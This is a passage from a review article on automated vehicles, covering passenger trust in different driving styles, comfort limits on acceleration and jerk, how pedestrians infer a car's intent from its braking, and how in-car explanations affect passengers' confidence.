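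One group rode in pods that drove in a human-like way, slowing at every junction and creeping forward as though checking for traffic. The other group's pods drove in a machine-like way, going straight through when the way was clear and stopping only when another pod was coming, often before the passenger could see it. Both styles were scripted. The researchers expected people to prefer the human-like style, but average trust on Jian's scale, scored here as a total from 12 to 84, was slightly higher for the machine-like style on every trip, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). The experiment had only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of the size it observed, so it doesn't show that the two styles are equally good.

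The interviews explain the split better than the averages do. Some passengers found the creeping reassuring because a person would do the same, but others thought it odd in a machine that should see in every direction. One passenger in the machine-like pod could not understand how it had stopped for a vehicle it seemed unable to detect. Passengers also complained about sharp turns, more often in the machine-like condition, so the two groups differed in how the ride felt as well as in how the pods handled junctions.

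Experience affected trust more clearly than driving style did. Trust rose by an average of 7 points from the first trip to the fourth, more than the gap between the styles on any trip. Manchon and colleagues also found that trust rose with experience. From 90 candidates, they selected the 20 who trusted automated driving most and the 20 who trusted it least, and gave them about half an hour of automated motorway driving in a simulator, including two critical situations. Trust increased in both groups. A developer who compares a new style on people's fourth ride with an old style on their first could therefore mistake the effect of familiarity for an improvement in style.

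High ratings from trials on public roads can be hard to interpret because there is nothing to compare them with. StreetWise was a commuter trial in London run by the self-driving company Five, the transport research organisation TRL and the insurer Direct Line Group. TRL's *StreetWise reveals consumer confidence in autonomous vehicles* (2020) reports that 96% of participants rated the journey as positive or very positive, and 86% said it exceeded their expectations. TRL credits the car's safe distances, its handling of obstacles and the project's safety protocols. But a rating of the whole journey cannot separate these causes, and the 86% figure may reflect participants' expectations as much as the driving. The organisations that published the figures had also built or backed the project.

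Unlike volunteers in a trial, paying robotaxi passengers weigh the driving against the fare and the arrival time, and those who dislike the driving can book something else next time. Ratings from a commercial service would therefore be more realistic in reflecting these trade-offs, but would come increasingly from people who already like how the car drives.

### From ratings to limits on acceleration and jerk

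A planner cannot use an instruction such as "drive defensively" until someone expresses it in numbers. These are usually limits on acceleration, which includes braking and cornering, and on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Braking suddenly produces more jerk than pressing the brake gradually.

To derive a limit, researchers expose people to controlled movements, collect their ratings and fit a curve relating discomfort to the size of the movement. Someone then has to decide how much discomfort is tolerable. In *Thresholds, comfort and maximum acceptability of horizontal accelerations associated with car driving*, Wertheim and Hogema distinguish the points at which people notice an acceleration, find it uncomfortable and no longer accept it. Engineers can put the chosen value in the planner as a hard cap or as a penalty that grows as a trajectory approaches it.

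de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, collected such ratings from 23 people in a moving simulator. The participants kept their eyes closed while the cabin made 136 short movements forwards, backwards and sideways, with peak accelerations of 0.4 to 2 m/s² and jerks of up to 15 m/s³. They gave an average movement the value 100 and scored the others relative to it, so that 200 meant twice as uncomfortable.

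People use numbers differently, so each participant also said which numbers matched seven verbal grades from "excellent" to "terrible". The researchers used these answers to convert everyone's scores to one scale. Unlike standardising each person's scores, this keeps the difference between a person who found most movements good and one who found most of them bad.

Discomfort rose with peak acceleration, by an amount that depended on direction. Surprisingly, movements with higher jerk were more comfortable, probably because they were shorter. A smooth pulse with peak acceleration *A* and peak jerk *J* lasts 2π*A*/*J*. With a peak acceleration of 0.75 m/s², doubling the peak jerk from 4 to 8 m/s³ shortens the pulse from about 1.2 to 0.6 seconds, and the body reaches only half the speed before the movement reverses. The finding doesn't justify abrupt braking, because a car that has to stop at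 a crossing must lose all its speed however abruptly it starts to brake.

De Winkel and colleagues show in their review that older limits vary widely. Hoberock surveyed research on public transport in 1976, and Förstberg studied sideways movement in Swedish trains in 2000. ISO 22179, an international standard for adaptive cruise control, sets limits that vary with speed but gives no empirical grounds for them. The table lists these limits beside the two styles from the Swedish test course, converted to the same units.

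| Basis | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoberock: probably acceptable, speeding up or braking | up to 1.08–1.47 | up to 2.94 |
| Förstberg: 20% report discomfort, sideways | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Förstberg: 50% report discomfort, sideways | 1.18 | 0.60 |
| ISO 22179: speeding up | 2–4 | not given |
| ISO 22179: braking | 3.5–5 | 2.5–5 |
| Ekman and colleagues, defensive: braking | 1.0–1.3 | not given |
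| Ekman and colleagues, aggressive: braking | 1.7–3.1 | not given |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of question. Basing Förstberg's acceleration limit on 50% of passengers instead of 20% raises it by 40%, and no experiment can determine which percentage a developer should choose. Part comes from data processing, because jerk data are noisy and researchers filter them before analysis. A different filter changed Förstberg's thresholds to 0.52 m/s² for acceleration and 1.18 m/s³ for jerk, nearly tripling the jerk threshold.

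Comfort ratings also depend on the vehicle. Haselberger and colleagues' passive style allowed sideways accelerations of up to 3.9 m/s², more than three times the level at which half of Förstberg's train passengers reported discomfort, yet it scored 8.4 out of 10 for comfort. Train passengers may be standing or may not see the bend coming, whereas the simulator's passengers sat in a car seat and watched the road. The simulator's moving platform also can't reproduce long cornering forces in full.

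A braking limit based on trust would also differ from one based on comfort. Ekman and colleagues' aggressive style braked at up to twice Hoberock's highest acceptable value and still received a median trust score of 5 out of 7. If a developer capped braking at the point where trust began to fall, passengers might put up with harder braking than they would call comfortable.

The deceleration limit determines where the car has to start slowing for the crossing. Under constant braking the stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. From 30 km/h the car needs about 24 metres at Hoberock's 1.47 m/s², plus about 2 metres while the braking builds up at his jerk limit. At 3.5 m/s² it needs about 10 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, a planner that never brakes harder than 1.47 m/s² will not stop in time. The planner therefore has to exceed the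 comfort limit when safety requires it, and the ratings behind that limit contain no information about when that is. De Winkel and colleagues' participants never felt more than 2 m/s², and they had their eyes closed, so they rated the movement without seeing any reason for it.

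## How pedestrians read and rate a car's motion

Pedestrians decide whether to cross in front of an approaching car mainly from its motion. Most people say they make eye contact with the driver first, but *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) calls this a misconception, because people on foot generally cannot see the driver. In research that Parkin, Crawford and colleagues (2022) cite in *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles*, pedestrians could not tell where the driver was looking in 90% of cases. An empty driver's seat therefore removes less information than one might expect.

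### Speed, distance and braking

While a car is still far away, a pedestrian has to judge whether she can cross before it arrives. Her safety depends on the time gap, which is the car's distance divided by its speed, but people rely heavily on distance. If two cars are both four seconds away, the faster one is further off, and people are more willing to cross in front of it. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2021) reports this pattern and notes that it leaves people a smaller safety margin.

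*Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Tian and colleagues, who attribute the error to looming, the rate at which the car's image grows in the eye. For a car of width *w* at distance *d* and speed *v*, this rate is roughly *wv*/*d*². At 30 km/h, a car 1.8 metres wide that is four seconds away is at a distance of 33 metres, and its image widens by about 0.8 degrees a second. At 50 km/h, the same car is 56 metres away and its image widens by only 0.5 degrees a second, so it looks less urgent even though it will arrive just as soon.

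*Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) summarizes research showing that people take a low speed as a sign that a car is yielding, especially when it is close. Braking mainly influences late decisions. People who cross early, while the car is some distance away, behave much the same whether or not it is going to stop. Drivers can also make people more confident by braking more than necessary or stopping well short of the crossing.

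### The probability of each goal

Dragan and Srinivasa turn this kind of inference into a formula. They assume that the observer expects efficient motion and so gives every path a robot might take a score, which is lower for more efficient paths. The score could be the length of the path for a robot arm, or the effort of changing speed for a car. The path to a goal with the lowest score is the most predictable, and the probability of other paths falls exponentially as their scores rise.

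The observer then applies Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal, given the path so far, is proportional to her initial probability for that goal multiplied by the probability of seeing this path if the goal were the true one. To calculate the latter, Dragan and Srinivasa compare the paths to the goal that begin in the observed way with all the paths to it. Adding up every path is impractical, but the cheapest path can stand in for each sum. The cost already incurred is the same for every goal and cancels out, which leaves

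*P*(goal | path so far) ∝ *P*(goal) × exp(*V*<sub>start</sub> − *V*<sub>now</sub>)

where *V* is the cost of the cheapest way to reach that goal, first from the starting point and then from the present position. A goal gains probability when the motion has made it cheaper to reach, relative to the alternatives.

To score a whole path, Dragan and colleagues average the probability of the true goal over time and give early moments more weight:

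legibility = ∫ *P*(true goal | path up to *t*) (*T* − *t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*

*T* is the duration of the motion. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the observer guesses correctly from the start. A planner can begin with an ordinary path and alter it in small steps that raise the score. Without a constraint, the planner would keep exaggerating the motion until it confused people, so *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limits how far the path may depart from what observers expect.

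### Three ways to stop at the same crossing

Applying the formula to the zebra crossing requires some simplifying assumptions. A car is 24 metres from the stop line at 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, and the pedestrian thinks it equally likely to stop at the line or pass at its original speed. The cost of a goal is the effort of changing speed steadily over the remaining distance. If effort is measured as squared acceleration added up over time, the cost is (*v* − *u*)²(*v* + *u*)/2*d*, where *v* is the present speed, *u* the speed the goal requires at the line and *d* the distance left. A weight of 0.2 on this cost sets how strongly she expects the car to drive efficiently.

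The gentle stop brakes at about 1.45 m/s² from the start. The late stop keeps its speed until 10 metres before the line and then brakes at about 3.5 m/s². A third car brakes at 3.5 m/s² for the first second and then slows gently to the line.

After one second, the late-braking car is 15.7 metres away at full speed. Stopping would take 18.5 units of effort instead of the original 12.1, while passing still takes none. The odds of a stop are therefore exp(0.2 × (12.1 − 18.5)), or 0.28 to 1, a probability of 22%. For the gentle car, the effort of stopping has fallen to 10.0 and the effort of passing at the original speed has risen to 1.0, so the probability of a stop is 65%.

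| | Gentle from 24 m | Firm from 10 m | Firm for 1 s, then easing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a stop after 0.5 s | 56% | 38% | 77% |
| After 1 s | 65% | 22% | 93% |
| After 1.5 s | 76% | 7% | 95% |
| After 2 s | 88% | 9% | 97% |
| After 2.5 s | 96% | 77% | 98% |
| Distance left when she is 90% sure | 9.7 m | 3.9 m | 18.2 m |
| Legibility over the first 3 s | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Time until the car stops | 5.8 s | 4.1 s | 8.2 s |

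For two seconds, the late stop gives the pedestrian growing reason to believe that the car will not stop. Gentle braking avoids this but is not especially clear. After 2.1 seconds she is 90% sure that the car will stop, only half a second sooner than with the late stop. If the weight were 0.05, meaning that she expected efficient driving much less strongly, she would reach 90% first with the late stop. The third car is easy to read because it brakes early and visibly, even though it then takes the longest to stop.

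Her estimate also depends on the probability she starts with. At a zebra crossing where she expects most drivers to give way, she might start at 80%, and after one second of the late approach she would still put the chance of a stop at 53%. The model also assumes that she knows speed and distance exactly, which the looming results contradict.

Researchers can test such predictions by asking people. Scarì and colleagues describe a method from Lichtenthäler and colleagues in which participants predict the robot's next movement and say how confident they are. Afterwards they rate whether the robot did what they expected and how surprising its movement was. The questions asked during the encounter correspond closely to the probabilities in the formula, but they may also make participants pay more attention to the car than they would in the street.

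### Ratings from the kerb

Parkin and colleagues recruited 134 people in Britain who mainly walked, cycled or drove. On closed campus roads, an automated Land Rover drove over a zebra crossing, overtook a parked car and turned right into a side road. It did each manoeuvre both with and without someone it had to give way to. The pedestrians and cyclists watched from the footway, while the drivers sat in the vehicle beside a safety driver. A researcher pushing a dummy in a pushchair played the pedestrian, and another towed a child's trailer behind a bicycle. After each manoeuvre, participants rated their trust from 0 to 10. They also rated the same events in a simulator, where everyone sat inside the vehicle.

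| | Road: nobody | Road: pedestrian | Road: cyclist | Simulator: nobody | Simulator: pedestrian | Simulator: cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | 8.4 | 8.1 | – | 7.3 | 8.1 | – |
| Parked car | 7.7 | – | 8.2 | 7.9 | – | 7.8 |
| Side road | 8.1 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 8.1 |

Parkin and colleagues conclude that trust was higher when the vehicle had to give way to a cyclist. On the road, this held for overtaking the parked car but not for the side road, where the differences were not significant. In the simulator, it held for the side road but not for overtaking. When the car stopped for a pedestrian at the zebra crossing, trust fell slightly on the road but rose in the simulator. The rise probably reflects the simulator's noisy start, because the empty crossing always came first.

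A cyclist may raise trust by giving the car a visible reason to wait, as oncoming cars seem to have done in the earlier British overtaking trial. One participant wrote that, as a cyclist, they appreciated the car's "overly cautious approach". Parkin and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian on the crossing may instead remind people of the danger. The fixed order may also explain the result for the parked car. Everyone saw the vehicle wait for the cyclist just before it overtook with the road clear, so the second manoeuvre may have looked hasty by comparison.

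Ratings did not differ significantly between pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. However, only 95 people completed enough of the road trial for analysis, about thirty in each group, and the pedestrians only watched the vehicle, without having to decide whether to step in front of it. The trial also tested the effect of other people being present, not of different ways of braking, so a developer could not use its ratings to choose between an early and a late stop.

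The 2019 virtual-reality study *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, by Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues, examined driving style. Zou, Ogle and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles*, report that aggressive driving lowered pedestrians' trust in that study, particularly at crossings without traffic lights. This makes sense because a red light gives pedestrians a reason to expect the car to stop, however it approaches. Kalatian and Farooq (2020), in *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality*, report that trust in the same study correlated strongly with where pedestrians looked, their distance to a collision and the time they spent jaywalking.

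Zou and colleagues had fifty people wear a headset and fetch food from across a multilane road with no crossing nearby. Some cars showed a yellow signal and gave way only if the pedestrian entered their path. Others showed a blue signal, drove in close groups and never gave way. The rest behaved like the yellow-signal cars but showed no signal. After training and 27 road crossings, the average attitude score rose from 2.92 to 3.80 out of 5, and belief that the cars could detect and deal with pedestrians rose from 3.09 to 3.64.

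Participants answered these questions only before and after the session, so the rise can't be attributed to any one kind of car. There was no comparison group, and the training had explained what the signals meant. People who trusted the yellow signal showed larger increases, but they also rated the signal at the end, when general satisfaction could have raised both scores. Zou and colleagues also conclude that aggressive pedestrians were less likely to change their views. They base this on a separate question about walking out despite a blue signal (p = 0.07), but their questionnaire measure of aggressive behaviour did not predict the change (p = 0.86).

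### Trust and the decision to cross

Pedestrians who trust a car more are not always more willing to cross in front of it. Tran and colleagues describe an experiment by Velasco and colleagues in which people who recognised a car as automated trusted it more but were less inclined to cross. They may have answered the trust questions with a future, better car in mind.

Ye and colleagues measured trust, perceived risk and crossing decisions together. They showed 603 people in China a first-person video of nine automated trucks passing at 20 km/h, with gaps that grew from 2 to 9 seconds. Participants pressed a button at the last moment they felt it was safe to cross. On average they accepted a gap of 5.35 seconds, and about 10% accepted 3 seconds or less.

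Trust in the trucks' safety had no significant direct effect on the accepted gap. People with more trust perceived less risk (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who perceived more risk chose longer gaps (0.49). Through this indirect effect, a person one standard deviation higher in trust would accept a gap only about 0.08 standard deviations shorter (−0.17 × 0.49). People who said they often broke traffic rules also accepted shorter gaps.

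Each gap was longer than the one before, so it is hard to tell whether participants who accepted longer gaps were cautious or wanted to watch a few trucks first. Participants pressed a button instead of walking, and nearly four-fifths were under 35. The trucks never slowed, so the study shows only how people judge gaps, not how they read braking.

Waiting time is another substitute for a rating. Kalatian and Farooq analysed safe crossings by about 180 people in virtual reality experiments around Toronto and treated a shorter wait as a sign of greater trust. The presence of automated vehicles was among the main factors associated with longer waits. Wide lanes and dense traffic also lengthened waits, and people may have needed time to work out an unfamiliar vehicle, so a long wait might not reflect distrust.

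### Cars that react

Most pedestrian experiments use cars with a fixed speed profile. In an actual encounter, the pedestrian leans forward, the car slows a little, and each adjusts to the other. The framework that Scarì and colleagues proposed in 2025 for testing controllers designed to do this has four domains:

- **Interaction effect:** what the encounter does to the person, including trust and perceived safety.
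- **Interaction perception:** whether the person finds the car legible and socially appropriate.
- **Interaction effort:** the attention and work that the encounter demands of the person.
- **Interaction ability:** how well the car does its task and responds to people.

They suggest taking at least one measure from each domain. For example, a car that never collides but makes everyone watch it closely would score well on ability and badly on effort.

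In one case study, twenty drivers merged on a simulated motorway, sometimes with each other and sometimes with an automated car. They were told that every car had a human driver, and they used steering-wheel buttons to report how safe they felt. Drivers looked at the automated car for longer than at human-driven cars, and felt safe less often after merging with it. One said that it "didn't know what he wanted to do", which describes illegible motion. Collisions occurred in about 3% of trials with the automated car and 1% with humans, a difference that was not statistically significant.

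Scarì and colleagues left collisions out of the other analyses, so the safety ratings omit the worst encounters. Part of the controller's awkwardness may come from the retuning it needed for their simulator. The participants were drivers, protected by their own cars, but the framework would suit pedestrians with few changes. Researchers could use it to test whether a car that pedestrians rate highly also lets them decide quickly and easily.

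### Lights and displays

An external display can show pedestrians what a car is about to do before they can tell from its motion. Researchers have tried text, smiling faces, walking figures and coloured lights. Zou and colleagues cite several experiments in which displays shortened pedestrians' waits and sped up their crossing decisions. Parkin and colleagues describe a survey in which people who had watched a driverless vehicle wanted to know that it had detected them, and preferred lights and beeps to text or speech.

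Displays add to what pedestrians learn from a car's motion but don't replace it. Tran and colleagues report that people in one study still tended to choose gaps as they would with ordinary traffic, even when the car displayed advice. In another study, people found messages harder to understand on large vehicles. Almost all of the 31 studies in their review paired one pedestrian with one vehicle at a time, and none had several pedestrians facing a single vehicle. On a busy street, a sign telling one pedestrian to walk could mislead another the car hasn't detected.

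*Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) varied both a car's motion and its display in the same experiment. The car approached at roughly 50 km/h and either kept a constant speed or braked at about 2.8 m/s², stopping over 35 metres in five seconds, 4 metres from the pedestrian. On some approaches, flashing pedestrian icons accompanied the braking, or a flashing automated-vehicle icon indicated that the car would not yield.

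The yielding icons came on as the braking began, so they could confirm the motion but gave no earlier warning. The displays also matched what the car did, so the two cues can't be separated. An experiment to find out which one people rely on would need a car that signals "walk" and keeps going, a failure that a real system could produce. Unlike a display, early braking both communicates the car's intention and makes the car less dangerous.

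### The time cost, and cars that always yield

In the crossing example, the most legible stop took 8.2 seconds, twice as long as the late one. The car loses that extra time only if the pedestrian waits for it to stop. Suppose instead that she sets off as soon as she is 90% sure and needs 2.5 seconds to clear the lane. If the car brakes early and firmly, she is clear after 3.4 seconds. That car can slow for one second, hold 17.5 km/h and reach the line at 4.6 seconds, 1.2 seconds after she is clear, without stopping. The late-braking car stops at 4.1 seconds, waits until she is clear at 5.1, and then has to pull away from a standstill.

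Experiments that Zou and colleagues cite support this reasoning. Early deceleration made pedestrians more comfortable, and the car could speed up again without stopping completely. The benefit of avoiding a full stop is lost if the pedestrian hesitates or never meant to cross. Hesitation also delays the traffic behind the car, and Ye and colleagues point out that every truck in a platoon has to stop when the first one does.

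Another problem arises if pedestrians learn that automated cars always give way. They then benefit from walking out at once instead of looking for a gap, a possibility the urban planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball raised in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). On a busy street the car might hardly move, which robotics researchers call the freezing robot problem.

The legibility formula shows why this is also dangerous. If experience has taught the pedestrian to start out 99% sure that the car will stop, instead of 50%, she is still 88% sure 1.5 seconds into the late approach, when the car is 11.5 metres from the line and travelling at full speed. Her strong expectation largely outweighs the evidence from its speed that it may not stop. If the car has not detected her, it will reach the line 1.4 seconds later.

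Experiments can teach the same habit. In five of the 31 studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed, the car slowed on every trial, and according to one of the five, participants might start stepping out without checking. High trust ratings from such a study could mean only that participants had learned the car always stops, in which case they would be weak evidence of how well people read its braking.

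So far there is more argument than evidence about whether pedestrians will exploit cautious cars. Kalatian and Farooq found that pedestrians waited longer around automated vehicles, and trust had a tiny effect on the gaps people accepted in front of trucks. But Parkin and colleagues cite a simulator study in which people with more trust were more willing to cross before the car had completely stopped. Most participants in these experiments had little or no experience of automated cars, and people have to learn that a car is cautious before they can exploit its caution.

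A car could discourage pedestrians from exploiting it by not always yielding. Zou and colleagues' negotiating cars kept their speed while the pedestrian stayed at the kerb but stopped for anyone who walked into their path, so people who took that risk still got to cross first. Camara and colleagues have tested a car that drives according to game theory and continuously adapts to the pedestrian's movements. A car can negotiate like this only where it has priority. Ye and colleagues left a zebra crossing out of their video because Chinese law requires trucks to yield to a pedestrian who is about to use one.

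## What to explain to passengers, and when

A passenger who feels an automated car stop may not know why. If she can't see a reason on the road, as may have happened on the clear road in the British overtaking trial, a message inside the car can give one. The designer has to decide whether the message should describe the action, the reason or both, and in how much detail. The designer also has to choose which manoeuvres need a message, when it should come, and whether to use speech, text or pictures.

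Suppose the car comes up behind a delivery van parked in its lane and waits because two cars are coming the other way. Here are four possible messages:

| Content | Message | What the passenger still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | "Waiting." | Why, and for how long |
| Reason only | "Oncoming cars." | Whether the car will wait or squeeze past |
| Both, in general terms | "Waiting because of other road users." | Which road users, so she can't check |
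| Both, in specific terms | "Waiting behind a parked van until two oncoming cars have passed." | Very little |

The last message gives her the most information, and also the most to find fault with. If the van is really queuing at a red light, she will realise from this message that the car has misjudged it, whereas the other three would hide the mistake.

### The action, the reason or both

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) compared spoken alerts in a simulated, partly automated car. Shen, Yang and colleagues summarise the results in *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020). Drivers who heard only the action ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Pedestrians ahead") drove better, preferred their messages, and reported the least anxiety and the most trust. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

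A driver can already feel the car braking, so a message about the action adds little and doesn't tell her where to look. Hearing both the action and the reason takes more effort, which may be why people disliked it. The safety benefit matters less in a driverless car, where the passenger doesn't drive.

Ma, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating what level of visual information inspires trust in a user*, found almost the reverse with a silent display. Thirty people sat in a stationary van and watched ten dashcam videos of about two minutes each, imagining that the vehicle was driving itself. Ten had no display. Ten had a tablet showing traffic signs and what the vehicle could detect, such as a parked vehicle in its lane. The last ten also saw what the vehicle was about to do, such as change lane.

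After each video, participants answered twenty questions, which gave a trust score between 20 and 140. The average was 91.3 without a display, 91.7 with a display of signs and detected objects, and 104.7 when the display also showed the vehicle's next action. Showing what the vehicle had detected therefore made almost no difference on its own. Ma and colleagues, who equate these pictures with Koo's reasons, suggest that people had to compare them with the road, which added work. No group saw the planned action alone, so the experiment can't show whether the reasons contributed to the higher score.

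The difference is also less certain than the published significance level (p < 0.001) implies. The test statistics match a comparison of ten video totals per group rather than ten people's scores. The third group's total was higher on every video, but the same ten people produced all those totals, so a few unusually trusting members could have raised every one. Some of the twenty questions were also about the feedback itself, so people may have been rating the display as well as the vehicle.

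The two experiments may have produced different results because one used speech and the other pictures, as Ma and colleagues suggest. The participants' roles also differed. Koo's drivers could act on a warning about pedestrians, while Ma's viewers could only wait to see what the vehicle would do.

### General or specific

*Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) varied how detailed the explanations were, but always gave both the action and the reason. The 39 participants took automated rides in a virtual-reality headset and heard spoken explanations. The general version called every traffic light a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user" and everything else that moved a "vehicle". The specific version named the cyclist or motorbike and gave the colour of the light.

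Perceived safety and anxiety did not differ significantly between the two versions, but the specific explanations gave people a stronger urge to take over, which the experiment did not allow. Omeiza and colleagues had made one of the 22 specific messages wrong, calling a car a van, to imitate a realistic error rate. Participants may have reacted to this mistake, or the detailed messages may have kept their attention on the driving.

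The route is another possible cause, because each version had its own route through the same virtual town, and the rides lasted 330 and 256 seconds. Omeiza and colleagues conclude that both versions had positive effects on perceived safety and anxiety, but showing this would require a ride without explanations for comparison, and they did not include one.

The right amount of detail may also depend on the person. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), a follow-up study that also examines errors in the car's perception, cites Ramon and colleagues, who argue that explanations should suit the context and that people who think more deliberately often prefer specific ones.

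More information on a screen doesn't necessarily help either. In one of the German shuttle studies published in 2026, Schneider and colleagues gave each of 14 passengers one of two displays in real traffic. The simpler one showed the speed and the view from the shuttle's laser scanners. The other added a map and an indicator that the shuttle was driving itself. Contrary to expectations, passengers with the simpler display found the interaction easier to understand and rated the ride higher overall. Schneider and colleagues warn that technical faults may have been more common with the fuller display, and that passengers with the simpler one may have been trying to please the researchers.

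### Before or after the action

In an experiment by Du and colleagues (2019), people trusted and preferred explanations given before the car acted. According to Shen and colleagues, the alternatives were an explanation afterwards, no explanation, and an explanation tied to an intervention. An early message prepares passengers for an action such as braking, so they don't have to make sense of it after being surprised.

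But at 150 words a minute, the specific message about the van takes 4.4 seconds, and a car travelling at 30 km/h covers 37 metres in that time. To finish before the car starts to brake, the message has to begin at least 4.4 seconds earlier, when the braking is still near the end of a five-second plan like the one in Waymo's dataset. That plan can still change, so if the oncoming cars turn off, the car may drive past the van after announcing that it would wait.

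When a child runs into the road, the car has no time to explain before it brakes. A designer could have it say a single word such as "Braking" immediately and give the reason once it has stopped. The timing experiment did not test this combination. It compared explanations given entirely before or entirely after the action, and the advantage it found for early explanations may not apply to emergencies.

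### Which manoeuvres need an explanation

Shen and colleagues argue that earlier research paid too little attention to whether passengers want an explanation at all. They showed 18 people, mostly students, 38 short driving videos online, without explanations. After each video, participants rated from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation would have been, and ranked four wordings. The wordings gave the action alone or with a reason, in the first person ("I'll slow down") or the third ("The car is about to slow down").

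Average ratings of how necessary an explanation was ranged from 2.27 to 8.22 across scenes. The standard deviation within a scene averaged 2.97 points, about half the gap between the lowest and highest averages. People tended to agree that near-crashes needed explaining but disagreed about ordinary driving. Aggressive drivers gave ratings 18% lower than cautious drivers did. Participants counted as aggressive if they described themselves that way, usually drove above 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, or often changed lanes unnecessarily.

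The results support explaining unusual events and letting passengers choose how much they hear about the rest. People would probably disagree about whether waiting behind a van needs an explanation. Shen and colleagues also scored 1,103 clips for how necessary an explanation was, and used them to develop a model that uses camera video to determine whether to offer one. Such a model predicts what people say they want, but it can't detect that a passenger has misunderstood an apparently routine stop, which may be when she most needs an explanation.

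The right amount of feedback may also depend on traffic. Ma and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Stanton and Young that measured drivers' situation awareness, or their grasp of what was happening around them. It was highest with little feedback in light traffic and with a moderate amount in medium and heavy traffic.

### Speech, text or a display

Participants in Ma and colleagues' experiment who had the fullest display thought it gave enough information but said it interfered with visual tasks such as using a phone. Omeiza and colleagues chose speech because passengers busy with something else may miss a visual message. In a shared vehicle, however, every passenger hears a spoken explanation that only one may want.

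Vehicles can convey some information without using words or requiring close attention. Omeiza and colleagues describe work by Kunze and colleagues that used an animated heartbeat to show how uncertain the automation was. The heartbeat helped operators calibrate their trust and made them more aware of the situation. A display at the edge of their vision also reduced workload and improved take-overs.

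The task affects the choice too. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (Kaufman, 2025) includes an experiment in which software coached people to drive a racing car in a moving simulator, sometimes by projecting the best line onto the track. Combining instructions with reasons was useful, but too much information overwhelmed learners. Kaufman recommends matching the form of a message to the task and to how much a person can take in. However, a passenger usually has nothing to do, unlike a learner, who must act on the message within seconds.

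Most of this evidence comes from simulators and videos. In *What and When to Explain?* (2023), Kim, Yeo and colleagues studied the content and timing of explanations on real roads, as Schneider and colleagues did with their displays. Real roads matter because a passenger can compare the message with the braking she feels as well as with what she sees.

### Wrong explanations of good driving

An incorrect explanation can lower people's opinion of a car's driving even when the driving is the same. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues showed this in *What Did My Car Say?* (2025), an online experiment with 232 people in the United States. Their average age was 23.6, and 73.7% were women. Each person saw nine simulated driving scenes, drawn at random from 27, and watched each scene three times with different explanations. The videos lasted 10 to 30 seconds, and the car gave its explanations on the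 dashboard and in a synthetic voice as it acted.

In the first version, both parts of the explanation were correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In the second, the reason was wrong, with a cyclist in place of the pedestrian. In the third, the action was wrong too: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." The videos played in random order. Afterwards the researchers removed three scenes in which the car had driven imperfectly, such as one where it broke the speed limit, leaving 24 scenes.

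After each video, participants rated the car and its explanation from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on the car or take control.

| | Both correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

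All the differences between versions were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The surprising difference is in confidence in the driving, because the car moved identically in all three versions. A developer who used these ratings to compare trajectories would score the same trajectory very differently depending on the words that accompanied it.

Participants may have been reasonable. If a car's explanation labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, that is some evidence that the car has misidentified her, and it might brake differently for the next person. The evidence is stronger if the message comes from the same process that controls the car, but viewers couldn't tell from the videos whether it did.

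Ratings also fell more when a mistake implied something more dangerous. The researchers divided the wrong descriptions of actions by whether the car would have crashed if it had done what the message described. Descriptions that implied a crash lowered confidence by a further 0.45 points and satisfaction by 0.46. The fall in comfort, 0.38 points, was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

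The driving situation also affected participants' ratings. Participants rated the risk of harm and the difficulty of driving in each scene after watching the version with the correct explanation. For each extra point of perceived harm, comfort fell by 0.43, confidence fell by 0.22, and the share who would rely on the car fell by 7.4 percentage points. For each extra point of difficulty, that share rose by 6 percentage points, perhaps because people doubted they could drive better themselves. Harm and difficulty usually rose together (r = 0.69), so the estimates of their separate effects depend heavily on the few scenes where they did not.

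A wrong reason lowered comfort more when the scene was difficult, but less when people considered it dangerous. Comfort in dangerous scenes was already low even with a correct explanation, so it may have had less room to drop. When both the action and the reason were wrong, neither danger nor difficulty significantly changed the loss of comfort.

Kaufman and colleagues advise designers to get the description of the action right before working on the reason. Their averages don't clearly support that order. On all four measures, giving a wrong reason caused a larger drop than adding a wrong action to it. Confidence fell by 1.48 points when only the reason was wrong, and by another 0.84 when the action was wrong too. The first mistake of either kind may cause the larger drop, but the experiment had no version with only the action wrong, so this wasn't tested. Participants rated the accuracy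 of the two parts as about equally important (3.96 and 3.91 out of 5).

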